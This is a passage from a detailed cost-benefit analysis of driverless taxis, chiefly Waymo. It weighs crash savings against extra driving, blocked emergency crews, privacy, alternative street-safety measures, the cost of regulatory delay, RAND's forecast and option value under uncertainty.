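| Source of the crash costs | Human drivers, cents per mile | Driverless, cents per mile | Break-even growth, crashes only | Break-even growth with congestion, noise and air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's rates, low value for milder injuries | 74 | 10 | 7.5-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Waymo's rates, average injury-crash value | 134 | 24 | 5.6-fold | 3.8-fold |
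| Insurance Institute's rates, average injury-crash value | 53 | 10 | 5.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| USDOT's urban average, cut by 82% | 18 | 3 | 5.6-fold | 1.8-fold |

The growth figures use the costs before rounding. In the first row, crash costs alone allow 7.5-fold growth rather than 5.6-fold, because serious crashes, which cost the most, fall by more than injury crashes overall. The last row shows how little room for growth there could be on streets where human drivers already crash less. The 14.3 cents is an average for all urban driving, so an extra car in a city center at rush hour surely costs other people more.

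Counting the harm from carbon dioxide would lower the break-even further. USDOT used to price it at 11 cents per urban mile for an average car, which would bring the first row down from 3.5-fold to about 2.7-fold. But according to USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a set of training slides, the department dropped its carbon prices in May 2025 after an executive order. This was a policy decision, not a response to new evidence about the climate. Waymo's cars are electric, so they probably cause less of this damage than the average car.

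### Empty cars and extra trips

Nearly half of Waymo's California miles are driven empty, so replacing a private car with a Waymo roughly doubles the driving needed for the same trip. This also reduces the safety gain. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles driven, or about 1.34 for every million miles driven with a passenger, so switching from a private car cuts injury crashes by 64% instead of 82%.

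Empty miles matter much less when a driverless car replaces a taxi, since human taxi drivers also drive around looking for passengers. *Why, Robot* (Smith, 2026) reports a study which found that driverless taxis spend as much time without passengers as ordinary taxis and don't reduce total miles. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* cites another report that found Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time empty than Uber's and Lyft's. Either way, the hope that shared driverless cars would reduce traffic has little support so far.

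It is harder to find out how many new trips people would take. In *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (2018), Mustapha Harb and colleagues tried to imitate a privately owned driverless car by giving 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week. The chauffeurs could run errands or drive the car home empty, as a driverless car might do to avoid a parking fee. The total distance the cars covered rose by 83%. Such a small, short study can't show what millions of people would do over years, especially if they had to pay. But an increase of about that size would cancel the gain in the table's last row.

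The closest precedent for driverless taxis is the arrival of Uber and Lyft. Gregory Erhardt and colleagues modeled San Francisco's traffic with and without them in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (2019). Weekday hours of traffic delay rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and would have risen by only 22% without the two companies. The 22% is a model estimate, but it suggests that convenient taxis can congest a city's streets. Waymo is still too small to have such an effect. By Hubbard's count, it gave about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026, a record for the company.

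If driverless taxis replaced private cars, drove half their miles empty and led people to take 30% more trips, total driving would rise to 2.6 times its current level. The city would still gain overall under Waymo's crash figures, roughly break even under the Insurance Institute's, and lose under USDOT's urban average. If the driverless taxis replaced human-driven taxis instead, the city would probably gain under any of these figures, because total driving would change much less.

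The worst case is a driverless ride that replaces a bus trip. A passenger who leaves a bus for a Waymo doesn't take a human-driven car off the road, because the bus still runs. The ride therefore adds 0.67 injury crashes per million miles instead of removing 3.10, and it adds traffic. Buses and trains are also very safe. Streetsblog USA cites the transport analyst Todd Litman's estimate that car drivers die at ten times the rate of transit passengers.

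### Time, mobility and the cost of the car

Extra trips also benefit the people who take them. USDOT values this benefit with the "rule of half". Suppose a trip used to cost $20 in fares, time and trouble, and now costs $16. Someone who already made the trip gains $4. Someone who makes it only because of the lower cost gains between nothing and $4, so the analyst assumes an average of $2. An empty car driving to its next pickup brings no such gain.

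The rule of half probably undervalues driverless cars for people who can't drive, since a blind person's alternative may have been to stay home. But the size of this benefit is unknown. Few studies had examined whether disabled people, the elderly or parents would want to use the cars and be able to, according to a British research review cited in *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019).

The value of freeing a driver's time may also be large, but any estimate is a guess. USDOT's slides value an hour of travel time at $21.80. At 20 mph, a mile takes three minutes, which costs $1.09. If being able to read or sleep instead of driving cut that cost by a quarter, the gain would be 27 cents a mile, nearly twice the total safety benefit in the table's last row. Nobody knows whether a quarter is the right share. People who switch from an ordinary taxi gain none of this benefit because they weren't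 driving before.

But driverless cars cost more to build. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* puts the cameras, lidar (laser sensors) and other hardware on each of Waymo's newest vehicles at about $20,000. Spread over 250,000 miles, that is 8 cents a mile. The hardware cost may fall, as Chinese manufacturers have cut the price of a lidar sensor from more than $50,000 to as little as $200 in a decade. The full cost also includes mapping and the remote staff who help cars that get stuck, but Waymo doesn't publish enough to estimate either. Driverless taxis save the driver's labor, which is why companies want to run them.

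A city council could easily add benefits that aren't separate from these. Property values might rise for shops near a popular pickup area, but USDOT warns that such increases mostly reflect the easier travel that the analyst has already counted. It also leaves new jobs and local spending to a different kind of analysis, because the workers and money would otherwise have been used for something else.

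### Blocked emergency crews and lost privacy

Many reports describe driverless cars getting in the way, but there is no reliable count of how often this happens per mile or how many minutes of delay it causes. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Zipper reports that a Waymo drove through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting new situations as they spread to more cities.

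An analyst can still calculate how many deaths the obstruction would have to cause to outweigh the crash savings. At 64 cents a mile, the savings from about 22 million miles equal the value of one life. Waymo now drives around 200 million miles a year, so delays to ambulances and fire engines would have to kill about nine people a year to cancel the benefit. On the smallest estimate in the table, two deaths a year would be enough. That number is low enough to justify cities starting to record every delay.

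Averages from ordinary days may also miss rare, large failures. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped in place and jammed major intersections. Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, cars running the same software can all fail at once. If a much larger fleet froze after an earthquake, it could block far more ambulances in an hour than the present fleet does in a year.

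Privacy is even harder to price. Analysts usually price something by looking at what people will pay for it, but nobody can buy a street without cameras. The cars also film people on the sidewalk, who, unlike passengers, haven't chosen to use them. Honest analysts would describe the loss of privacy in words instead of giving it a number, as USDOT advises for effects they can't quantify.

### Would other safety measures do more?

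Some critics accept that driverless cars may be safer but think cities should spend their effort elsewhere. Zipper argues that good policy means choosing the cheapest effective way to prevent deaths. His alternatives include devices in cars that stop drivers from exceeding the speed limit, restrictions on the size of SUVs, speed cameras, roundabouts, protected bike lanes and better bus service. He thinks many of these would cost very little and work quickly, whereas replacing human drivers will take decades.

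The strongest evidence for this comes from abroad. Americans are several times as likely to die in a crash as people in other rich countries, and those countries achieved their lower rates without driverless cars. Zipper points out that Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Local leaders credited measures such as lower speed limits, wider sidewalks, higher charges on cars and stricter enforcement.

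Bailey and Erickson describe the thinking behind such measures, known as the Safe System approach. Its supporters assume that people will always make mistakes, and they hold road designers responsible for keeping those mistakes from killing anyone. A roundabout, for example, slows cars down and makes them meet at an angle that causes less severe injuries. Sweden, the Netherlands and Australia adopted the approach in the 1990s. The World Resources Institute analyzed 53 countries between 1994 and 2015 and found that those using the approach had the lowest death rates and the fastest declines. Minnesota adopted it in the early 2000s, and road deaths there fell by 40% in ten years.

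Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Countries that redesign their roads may also have better hospitals or stricter driving tests, and deaths fell across the United States during the 2000s, so they would have fallen somewhat in Minnesota anyway. Bailey and Erickson also cite a Maryland study in which the rate of fatal crashes fell by 100% at intersections that got roundabouts. But deaths at any one intersection are rare, and engineers tend to rebuild an intersection after an unusually bad few years, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway. Still, slower cars and safer junctions very likely save lives, and the gap between the United States and Europe is too large to be explained by chance.

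The New Republic also objects that driverless cars are too scarce. American companies had fewer than 4,000 driverless taxis in 2026, in a country with 285 million registered vehicles. S&P Global Mobility expects driverless vehicles to make up only 0.5% of the US light-vehicle market in 2035. If that forecast is right, driverless cars are a very long way from saving the tens of thousands of lives that supporters talk about, and a city that wants fewer deaths this decade will have to rely mostly on changes to its streets.

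However, Zipper and The New Republic both say that cities can pursue other safety measures alongside driverless cars. The two mostly don't compete for public money, because private investors pay for Waymo, while the federal government pays for street redesign through programs such as Safe Streets for All, which offered $999.5 million in 2026 (Thorpe, 2026, *USDOT Announces $1B in "Safe Streets for All" 2026 Grant Funding*). Comparing lives saved per public dollar is useful for deciding what to spend on street redesign, but much less useful for deciding whether to let a company operate at its own expense.

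The alternatives also meet fierce resistance. Zipper himself calls it controversial to take traffic lanes away from cars. The New Republic reports that federal regulators find it extremely hard to require automatic braking or devices that stop drunk people from starting a car. A former head of the federal car-safety agency told the magazine that such a feature would take about 25 years to reach every vehicle. The United States still has no national law requiring people to wear seat belts. A fair comparison should therefore assume that street redesign, like driverless cars, will be introduced slowly and face opposition.

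The baseline changes if a city reduces crashes in other ways. If slower streets halved the injury crashes of both human drivers and Waymo's cars, the safety benefit in the table's first row would fall from 64 cents a mile to 32. That is a good reason to recalculate the benefit every few years, but saving the remaining lives would still be worthwhile.

The critics' more worrying claim is that driverless cars will crowd out other safety measures. Bailey and Erickson think companies' promises about safety have already silenced discussion of the alternatives, and Zipper expects politicians to put off unpopular decisions in the hope that technology will make them unnecessary. This could well happen, though neither article gives an example of a city that has done it. If a mayor canceled a plan for speed cameras because Waymo was coming, the deaths those cameras would have prevented should count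 against Waymo. A council can guard against this by refusing to treat a driverless-taxi permit as a substitute for its own safety program.

### Scoring the options without prices

Some people object to putting everything in dollars, and multi-criteria analysis offers them an alternative. The analyst lists everything that matters, asks people to score each option on each item, weights the scores by the item's importance, and adds them up. Suppose one option scores 9 for safety and 3 for privacy, and another scores 5 and 8. If safety gets 70% of the weight and privacy 30%, the first option wins by 7.2 to 5.9. If safety gets 40% and privacy 60%, the second wins by 6.8 to 5.4. People still have to trade safety against privacy, but they do it openly and without putting a dollar value on either.

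Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles*, used this method to compare four futures for American roads. The first kept only ordinary cars. In the second, companies could deploy driverless cars with no regulation. The third and fourth allowed driverless cars only in certain areas and with inspections, but one let private individuals own them and the other allowed only commercial fleets. Nineteen researchers, mainly from engineering, political science and philosophy, met in February 2020 and scored 13 harms and eight benefits, from deaths and traffic jams to loneliness and lost jobs. After each survey, they saw the group's results before answering the next.

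The regulated fleet had the fewest harms and the most benefits, slightly ahead of regulated private ownership. Unregulated deployment did clearly worse than either, although the panel thought it might be at least as good for economic activity. The existing system had the most harms. The greatest improvement was for people such as elderly drivers who have lost their licenses. Job losses followed a different pattern from the other harms.

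The ranking deserves less trust than a crash count, because it records what 19 academics expected before driverless taxis were common. Seeing one another's scores may also have pushed them toward agreement. Some criteria overlap, since the harms include injuries to people outside the car and the benefits include a fall in pedestrian injuries. One of the eight benefits was "ensuring oversight and accountability", which gave the regulated options an advantage before anyone scored them.

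Even so, the survey compares several ways of introducing driverless cars, whereas the sum in dollars covers only one company's present service. Waymo's service is close to the regulated fleet that the panel preferred, so its good results don't show that an unregulated market, or one where every family owned a driverless car, would do as well. The survey method can also account for harms that nobody knows how to price, but only if somebody includes them in the criteria. The 21 criteria that Dubljevic and colleagues used didn't include privacy, blocked ambulances or the power of a company that owns most of a city's cars.

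## What delay costs

A sum of benefits and harms per mile leaves out time. If driverless cars do more good than harm, a city that allows them in 2028 instead of 2027 loses a year of that benefit. This is the cost of delay, the benefits lost because a technology arrives later than it could have. Its size depends on how much safer the cars are, how many would have been on the road, and whether the city's refusal is what delayed them.

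### Two ways to get the decision wrong

People can die when a regulator approves something harmful or holds back something good, but the public usually notices only the deaths from a bad approval. The victims of a dangerous product can be identified, their families can sue, and reporters can ask which official approved it. When a regulator holds back something that would have saved lives, people go on dying of whatever was already killing them, and nobody can tell which of them would have lived. In *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, the economist Veronique de Rugy (2026) imagines a woman in Los Angeles who gets home because the cars around her were driverless, without her or anyone else ever knowing that she would otherwise have died.

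Officials who expect blame for only one of these errors will tend to be too cautious. The long American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines may be an example. But some victims of a bad approval are as hard to identify as the victims of delay. If a driverless fleet were 5% more dangerous than the drivers it replaced, nobody could tell which deaths were the extra ones.

Economists have argued about this trade-off in drug approval for decades. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers and faster decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. By their estimate, this gain clearly outweighed the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe, which was at most 56,000 years.

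However, they estimated the economic gain from earlier sales and converted it into years of life instead of counting patients who lived longer, so the result depends on how well sales reflect health. Counting only withdrawn drugs also misses harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs the agency approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, though FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is correct, hurrying a review can make the review worse, which is a different harm from approving a drug sooner.

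Both sides in the dispute over driverless cars compare them to medical treatments in trials. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argued in the New York Times that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone a placebo. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes this argument and an opposing one from an author of a book on driverless cars, who thinks regulators would have halted a drug trial that caused so many deaths. Schneier finds both arguments compelling.

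Slotkin's comparison is the better of the two. Patients die in many cancer trials, and a drug should be judged by whether more of them die with it than without it. But trials that stop early for benefit tend to overstate it, because researchers often stop when chance has made the results look unusually good. Waymo's results show little sign of this, since its advantage in serious-injury crashes has held up as its cars have driven more miles. A more serious problem with the comparison is that Waymo keeps changing its software, while a drug stays the same throughout its trial.

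Airbags show that a safety device can kill people and still be worth having. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues cite estimates in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that airbags had killed 320 Americans by 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 between 1975 and 2017. Engineers fixed many early faults after airbags were already in cars. Scanlon and his coauthors work for Waymo and chose a precedent that favors driverless cars, but a rule against any device that ever killed someone would have led to far more deaths than it prevented.

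### RAND's forecast

The best-known estimate of the lives lost by waiting comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. Companies then had only small fleets, mostly with trained drivers aboard, so the forecast rests on assumptions rather than crash records.

Kalra and Groves compared three rules. The most permissive let the public use driverless cars once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver. The others required the cars to be 75% or 90% safer. For each year, their calculation amounts to:

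Deaths = total miles × [(1 − s) × h + s × a]

Here s is the share of miles that are driverless, and h and a are the deaths per mile with human drivers and with driverless cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) explains that the user supplies everything that determines these values, including how fast travel grows, whether human-driven cars also become safer, and how quickly driverless cars spread and improve. The user also specifies whether driverless cars make people travel more and whether companies can upgrade the ones already on the road. The model only works out what follows from these assumptions, without predicting any of them.

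They ran 500 combinations of these assumptions. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term, and the permissive rule saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of the combinations. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* (2017) summarized the gain as thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. In some combinations, the permissive rule saved hundreds of thousands of lives even in the short term and more than half a million in the long term.

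RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures in detail:

| | Admit the cars early | Wait until they are nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Year the cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Time until 80% of miles are driverless | 40 years | 30 years |
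| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Almost all of the gain from allowing driverless cars 20 years sooner comes from starting their slow spread earlier, so that far more of them are on the road by the 2050s and 2060s. A rougher calculation than RAND's shows this. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the road without driverless cars, and adoption and safety both rise in a straight line. Allowing the cars in 2020 then saves about 840,000 lives by 2070, and waiting until 2040 saves about 430,000, nearly the same ratio as RAND's. Only 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving.

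The length of the wait therefore matters a great deal. If testing alone could have made the cars 90% safer by 2025, and they had then taken 30 years to spread, the same rough calculation gives about 860,000 lives saved, slightly more than admitting them in 2020 would save. If they took 40 years to spread, the five-year wait would lead to about 120,000 more deaths. Kalra and Groves recognized that the two policies could save about the same number of lives if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible because they expected the cars to improve mainly by driving many miles among the public.

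Some experts were skeptical, including Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association, who called the analysis "deeply speculative" and pointed out that nobody agreed on how to measure the cars' safety (Medical Xpress, *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*, 2017). He expected human and automated drivers to share the roads for decades and human error to remain the biggest danger. Kalra's husband had been an engineer on Google's driverless-car project and by then ran another driverless-vehicle company. RAND disclosed this and said it had not influenced the work.

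### How the forecast has held up

The cars improved much faster than in RAND's example. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven only about 50 million miles without a human driver, and the Insurance Institute already found 81% fewer injury crashes. That was far from widespread use, since Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. The condition that Kalra and Groves thought implausible seems to have been met, at least for city taxis that stay within mapped areas. A car that families could buy and drive anywhere, which is closer to what Kalra and Groves had in mind, would be harder to perfect with so few miles.

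The early scenario greatly overestimated adoption. If adoption had grown in a straight line, about 12% of American miles would be driverless by the end of 2026. Waymo drives around 200 million miles a year, or 0.006% of American miles. New technologies usually spread slowly at first, so a straight line probably sets the early figure too high, but the gap is a factor of 2,000. The scenario also had road deaths rising without driverless cars, but they have stayed fairly flat.

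RAND's central question was whether to allow cars that are barely safer than human drivers. That question no longer arises for Waymo on city streets, because its injury-crash rate would pass even a rule requiring cars to be 75% safer, although its record on deaths is still too short to settle the matter. Delay therefore has different consequences from those RAND calculated, since a city that keeps Waymo out today isn't accepting deaths now in exchange for a better car later. It gives up lives with no gain in safety, unless it is waiting for something else, such as evidence about snow or freeways.

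### How many lives a year of delay costs

To estimate the deaths from one year of delay, multiply the number of people who die on the roads each year by the share of miles that would have been driverless, and then by the reduction in the death rate:

Lives lost = deaths per year × driverless share × reduction in death rate

The federal safety agency's early estimate for 2025 was 36,640 deaths, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. If 5% of miles had been driverless, and driverless cars had 80% fewer deaths per mile:

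36,640 × 0.05 × 0.80 ≈ 1,470

The 80% is an assumption. It is close to the reduction in Waymo's injury crashes, but nobody has shown that deaths fall as much, so the table includes a more cautious 40% as well. It also shows how many taxis each share would require if each taxi drove 50,000 miles a year, roughly what American driverless taxis drive now.

| Share of US miles that are driverless | Taxis needed | Lives lost to a year's delay, with 80% fewer deaths per mile | With 40% fewer |
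|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006% (Waymo today) | 4,000 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 330,000 | 150 | 70 |
| 5% | 3.3 million | 1,470 | 730 |
| 25% | 16.5 million | 7,330 | 3,660 |

The last row agrees fairly well with an estimate from a business lobby, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Its *Innovation Highway Report* calculated that automating a quarter of American vehicles would prevent 5,000 to 9,000 deaths a year, depending on how capable the cars were. The report used 2021 for comparison, when there were roughly 43,000 road deaths. If the automated vehicles would otherwise have accounted for a quarter of those deaths, the estimate implies that automation would prevent about 47% to 84% of that quarter.

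The formula leaves out several things, including where taxis drive and how far they drive empty. City streets are less deadly per mile than rural highways, so city taxis that replaced 5% of the country's miles would replace driving that causes less than 5% of its deaths. If taxis replaced 5% of private-car miles but drove half their own miles without a passenger, each mile replaced would take two taxi miles. The reduction would then fall from 80% to 60%, and the number of lives saved from 1,470 to about 1,100.

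The first driverless cars may do more good than their share of miles suggests. Slotkin made this argument in a radio interview, NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), using a hypothetical example in which 30% adoption cuts deaths by 40%. Deaths can fall by more than the adoption rate because replacing either driver can prevent a collision between two cars. Suppose each driver has a 30% chance of being replaced, and each replacement prevents 80% of the crashes that driver would have had. The chance that a given collision still happens is then (1 − 0.24)² ≈ 0.58, so these collisions fall by 42%. Crashes involving only one vehicle, including most of those that kill pedestrians, would fall by 24%. Slotkin's figure of 40% is therefore about right for collisions between cars but too high for road deaths as a whole.

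At Waymo's current share of American driving, stopping every Waymo in the country for a year would lead to about two more deaths and about 620 more injury crashes. That harm isn't trivial, but it is far smaller than some advocates suggest. Gary Shapiro, in *Congress’ belated best shot to save American lives and prevent injuries*, wrote on behalf of the technology industry that every year of delay means "thousands of lives lost". Driverless cars would have to cover nearly 7% of American miles for a year's delay to cause even 2,000 deaths. John Stossel, in the libertarian magazine Reason, weighed a New York bill requiring a human driver in every taxi against the 100 Americans who die in cars every day, but nearly all of those deaths would happen whether or not the bill passed.

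The advocates have a better argument, which is that delay postpones the growth in driverless cars' use. Suppose driverless cars would cover 1% of miles in one year, 2% in the next, and so on up to 5%. With 80% fewer deaths per mile, they would save about 4,400 lives over the five years. If a ban stopped them for the first year and the same growth then began a year late, they would save about 2,930. The difference is 1,470 lives, the number they would have saved in the fifth year without the ban.

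Whatever the pattern of growth, if a delay moves the whole path back by a year, the number of additional deaths by any later date equals the number of lives the cars would have saved in the year before that date. A year's delay now could therefore eventually lead to thousands of additional deaths, even though it leads to only about two this year. This assumes that growth never catches up. A company that kept building cars and improving its software during the ban might return to its old path within a year or two, which would make the loss much smaller.

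The same reasoning applies to other safety measures. In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, Brooks (2026) urged Congress to require existing technology, such as systems that detect impaired drivers. Alcohol is involved in about 30% of American road deaths, or about 11,000 a year. If detectors covered 5% of miles driven and prevented 80% of the alcohol-related deaths on those miles, they would save about 440 lives a year. Stossel says that politicians who slow down Waymo have blood on their hands, and by that reasoning so do those who have put off drunk-driving detectors.

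### Whether permission or supply limits growth

A city's ban on driverless cars increases deaths nationally only if it reduces the country's total driverless miles. While a company has too few cars for all the cities that would take them, a ban in Boston may send the cars to Dallas instead. Boston then loses the benefit and Dallas gets it sooner, but that total hardly changes.

Supply seems to be a serious limit. American companies had fewer than 4,000 driverless taxis in 2026, and covering 5% of the miles driven in the country would take about 3.3 million. At $20,000 a car, the sensors and other hardware would cost $66 billion. Steve Newman, who writes about technology at Second Thoughts, puts the sensors at about $100,000 a car, which would raise the total to $330 billion. Companies would also need depots, charging stations and people to clean the cars.

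Still, Waymo's rides grew tenfold in about two years. If its mileage kept growing at that rate, driverless cars would reach 5% of American miles in just under six years. Few companies sustain such growth as they get bigger, and S&P Global Mobility assumes much slower growth in its forecast of 0.5% of the vehicle market in 2035. But the faster supply grows, the sooner a large city's refusal to allow driverless cars will leave some of them idle.

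In some places, lack of permission is already the main thing holding back driverless cars, as it was for Waymo's planned launch in London. The Manhattan Institute's *Why We Need Self-Driving Technology and How We Can Get It Faster* blames policy barriers for delaying both driverless taxis and trucks. Permission also affects supply, because investors won't pay for a factory if they expect the biggest cities to ban its cars. A ban could therefore do some harm nationally even while cars are scarce, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

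### Whether caution produced the good record

Newman thinks that once a company has a record like Waymo's, cities should "roll out the red carpet". He would speed up approval for depots and charging stations and help displaced workers find something else to do. A reader replied that Waymo's record may be so good because the company has expanded carefully. Newman agreed that companies should be cautious, but he objected to obstacles unrelated to safety testing, such as Boston's proposal to require a human in every driverless car.

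When Waymo tests in a new city for months before taking passengers, the delay may well help make the cars safe. If a city refuses a permit in order to protect taxi drivers' jobs, it may have a good reason, but the delay doesn't make the cars safer. Only the second kind of delay does all the harm that the formula gives. Advocates who count every month before launch as lost lives assume that the cars would have been just as safe without those months.

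Critics also doubt how well a safety record in one place predicts safety in another. Scanlon and colleagues describe a study of a driverless fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the company chose areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After the commercial launch, it drove in busier areas where the human crash rate was more than 30% above average. Streets differ this much within one city, so a record in Phoenix can't establish how safe the cars would be in Boston. Zipper quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who points out that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less.

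Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, warns in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that every software update or change in where the cars drive could undermine the earlier evidence. He told Zipper that companies should restart their count of miles after a major update. Waymo answered that it tests every major update on real roads and in simulation before release.

Koopman's objection is much stronger for deaths than for injuries. Waymo's cars drive nearly 4 million miles a week. Over that distance they normally have two or three injury crashes, while human drivers would have about 14. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, the company would probably notice within a week or two. The public would find out later, since Waymo released its figures through June only in late September. But if deaths rose and injuries didn't, even Waymo could take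 years to notice.

Waymo's injury rate has also been similar in all five areas with published results, even though the human rate varies widely among them. That is a fair reason to expect good results in another warm city with similar streets. It is much weaker evidence of how the cars would do in Boston in January, or in mostly driverless traffic. One of Newman's readers argued that nobody knows how the cars will behave in large numbers, since so far they have learned to drive almost entirely among humans.

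### What a bad crash can do

Kalra and Groves saw a danger in allowing driverless cars on the road too soon. Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash, even by a fairly safe car, could stop the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else. She thought the right policy was probably between allowing cars that were just better than average and waiting for near perfection. Groves feared that the public's reaction to early deaths could put the technology "on ice for 20 years", according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*.

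Such a backlash could be rational. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a country where every car is driverless and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children in school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. Many people would reject that outcome, even though the delay formula counts it as 30,000 lives saved a year. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives a more realistic example, in which fewer people in cars die but more cyclists do. In Waymo's results so far, injuries to pedestrians and cyclists have fallen sharply too, so they don't show this kind of shift.

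In August 2023, California regulators let Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped, but then pulled over to the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived. A human driver would probably have known that somebody was under the car.

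The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and within days the company took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the incident and fined it. Cruise also settled with the woman for roughly $10 million. General Motors shut the business down in December 2024.

It is hard to say how much of this the crash itself caused. Regulators might have been more lenient if Cruise had told them everything immediately, and General Motors was also losing a lot of money on the project. Five years earlier, Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* had argued that companies would be careful because they knew a serious crash could ruin them. Cruise had every reason to know this, but the risk of ruin didn't prevent the crash or make the company candid afterward.

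But the industry didn't stop. Waymo kept carrying passengers in San Francisco, and its tenfold growth came after the Cruise crash. Uber sold its driverless-car business some time after its fatal crash in 2018, while other companies carried on. These cases suggest that a terrible crash can end a company's driverless-car business without halting the technology for 20 years. A similar crash at Waymo could do more harm, because Waymo now does so much of the country's driverless driving that losing it would set the whole industry back.

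A delay can save time if it prevents a longer one. Suppose a bad crash would set driverless cars back by five years. Waiting one year to fix a fault is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that crash by more than 20 percentage points, ignoring any harm from the crash itself. A known fault, like the one that sent Waymo's cars past stopped school buses, could justify holding back expansion until engineers have fixed it. A general fear that something might go wrong is much less likely to justify a year's wait, because without a specific fault to fix, waiting probably wouldn't lower the chance of a crash by that much.

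## Deciding when harms are uncertain or irreversible

A city that allows driverless cars can ban them later. Waiting makes more sense when the harm would be irreversible and waiting would show whether it was coming.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry independently. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with the example of a forest. Farmers who clear the forest now can't get it back, but if they wait, they can still clear it later, when people know more about what it is worth. Delay has this value only if the decision is hard to reverse, its results are uncertain, and time brings new information.

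Suppose a government can deploy a new technology for two periods. The technology brings benefits worth 10 in each period, but there is a 10% chance that it also does harm worth 80 in each period. If it is harmful, everyone finds out at the end of the first period. Ignoring discounting, a period of deployment without that knowledge is worth:

10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2

If the government can withdraw the technology, it will do so on discovering the harm, and otherwise collect another 10:

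Deploy now: 2 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 11

The government could also wait for one period. If laboratory research reveals the answer in the meantime, it deploys only a harmless technology:

Wait: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

So it should deploy now. But if it can't withdraw the technology, a harmful one will go on costing 80 while yielding 10:

Deploy now: 2 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 80) = 4

Waiting is still worth 9, so the chance to decide later is now worth 5 more than immediate deployment. This depends on learning something during the wait. If only use can reveal the harm, the government will know no more in the second period than it did in the first, and waiting is worth just 2. It would do better to try the technology at 5% of full scale, provided that such a small pilot is enough to reveal the harm:

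Pilot: 0.05 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.05 × (10 − 80) = 8.75

The last term is the cost of being stuck with a harmful pilot, which is small because the pilot is small.

| | Deploy fully now | 5% pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can withdraw it, and waiting reveals the harm | 11 | 9.1 | 9 |
| Can't withdraw it, and waiting reveals the harm | 4 | 8.75 | 9 |
| Can't withdraw it, and only use reveals the harm | 4 | 8.75 | 2 |

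Irreversibility alone doesn't justify waiting. If the chance of harm were 5% instead of 10%, deploying an irreversible technology would be worth 12 and waiting 9.5. The two are equal when the chance is about 6.7%. Option value may also be small in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of value, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world.

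Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD's example is climate change, where a government that delays avoids spending money it can't recover but allows warming it can't reverse. Delaying a safer car has the same problem, because people die in crashes that the car would have prevented.

### Why adoption might be gradual

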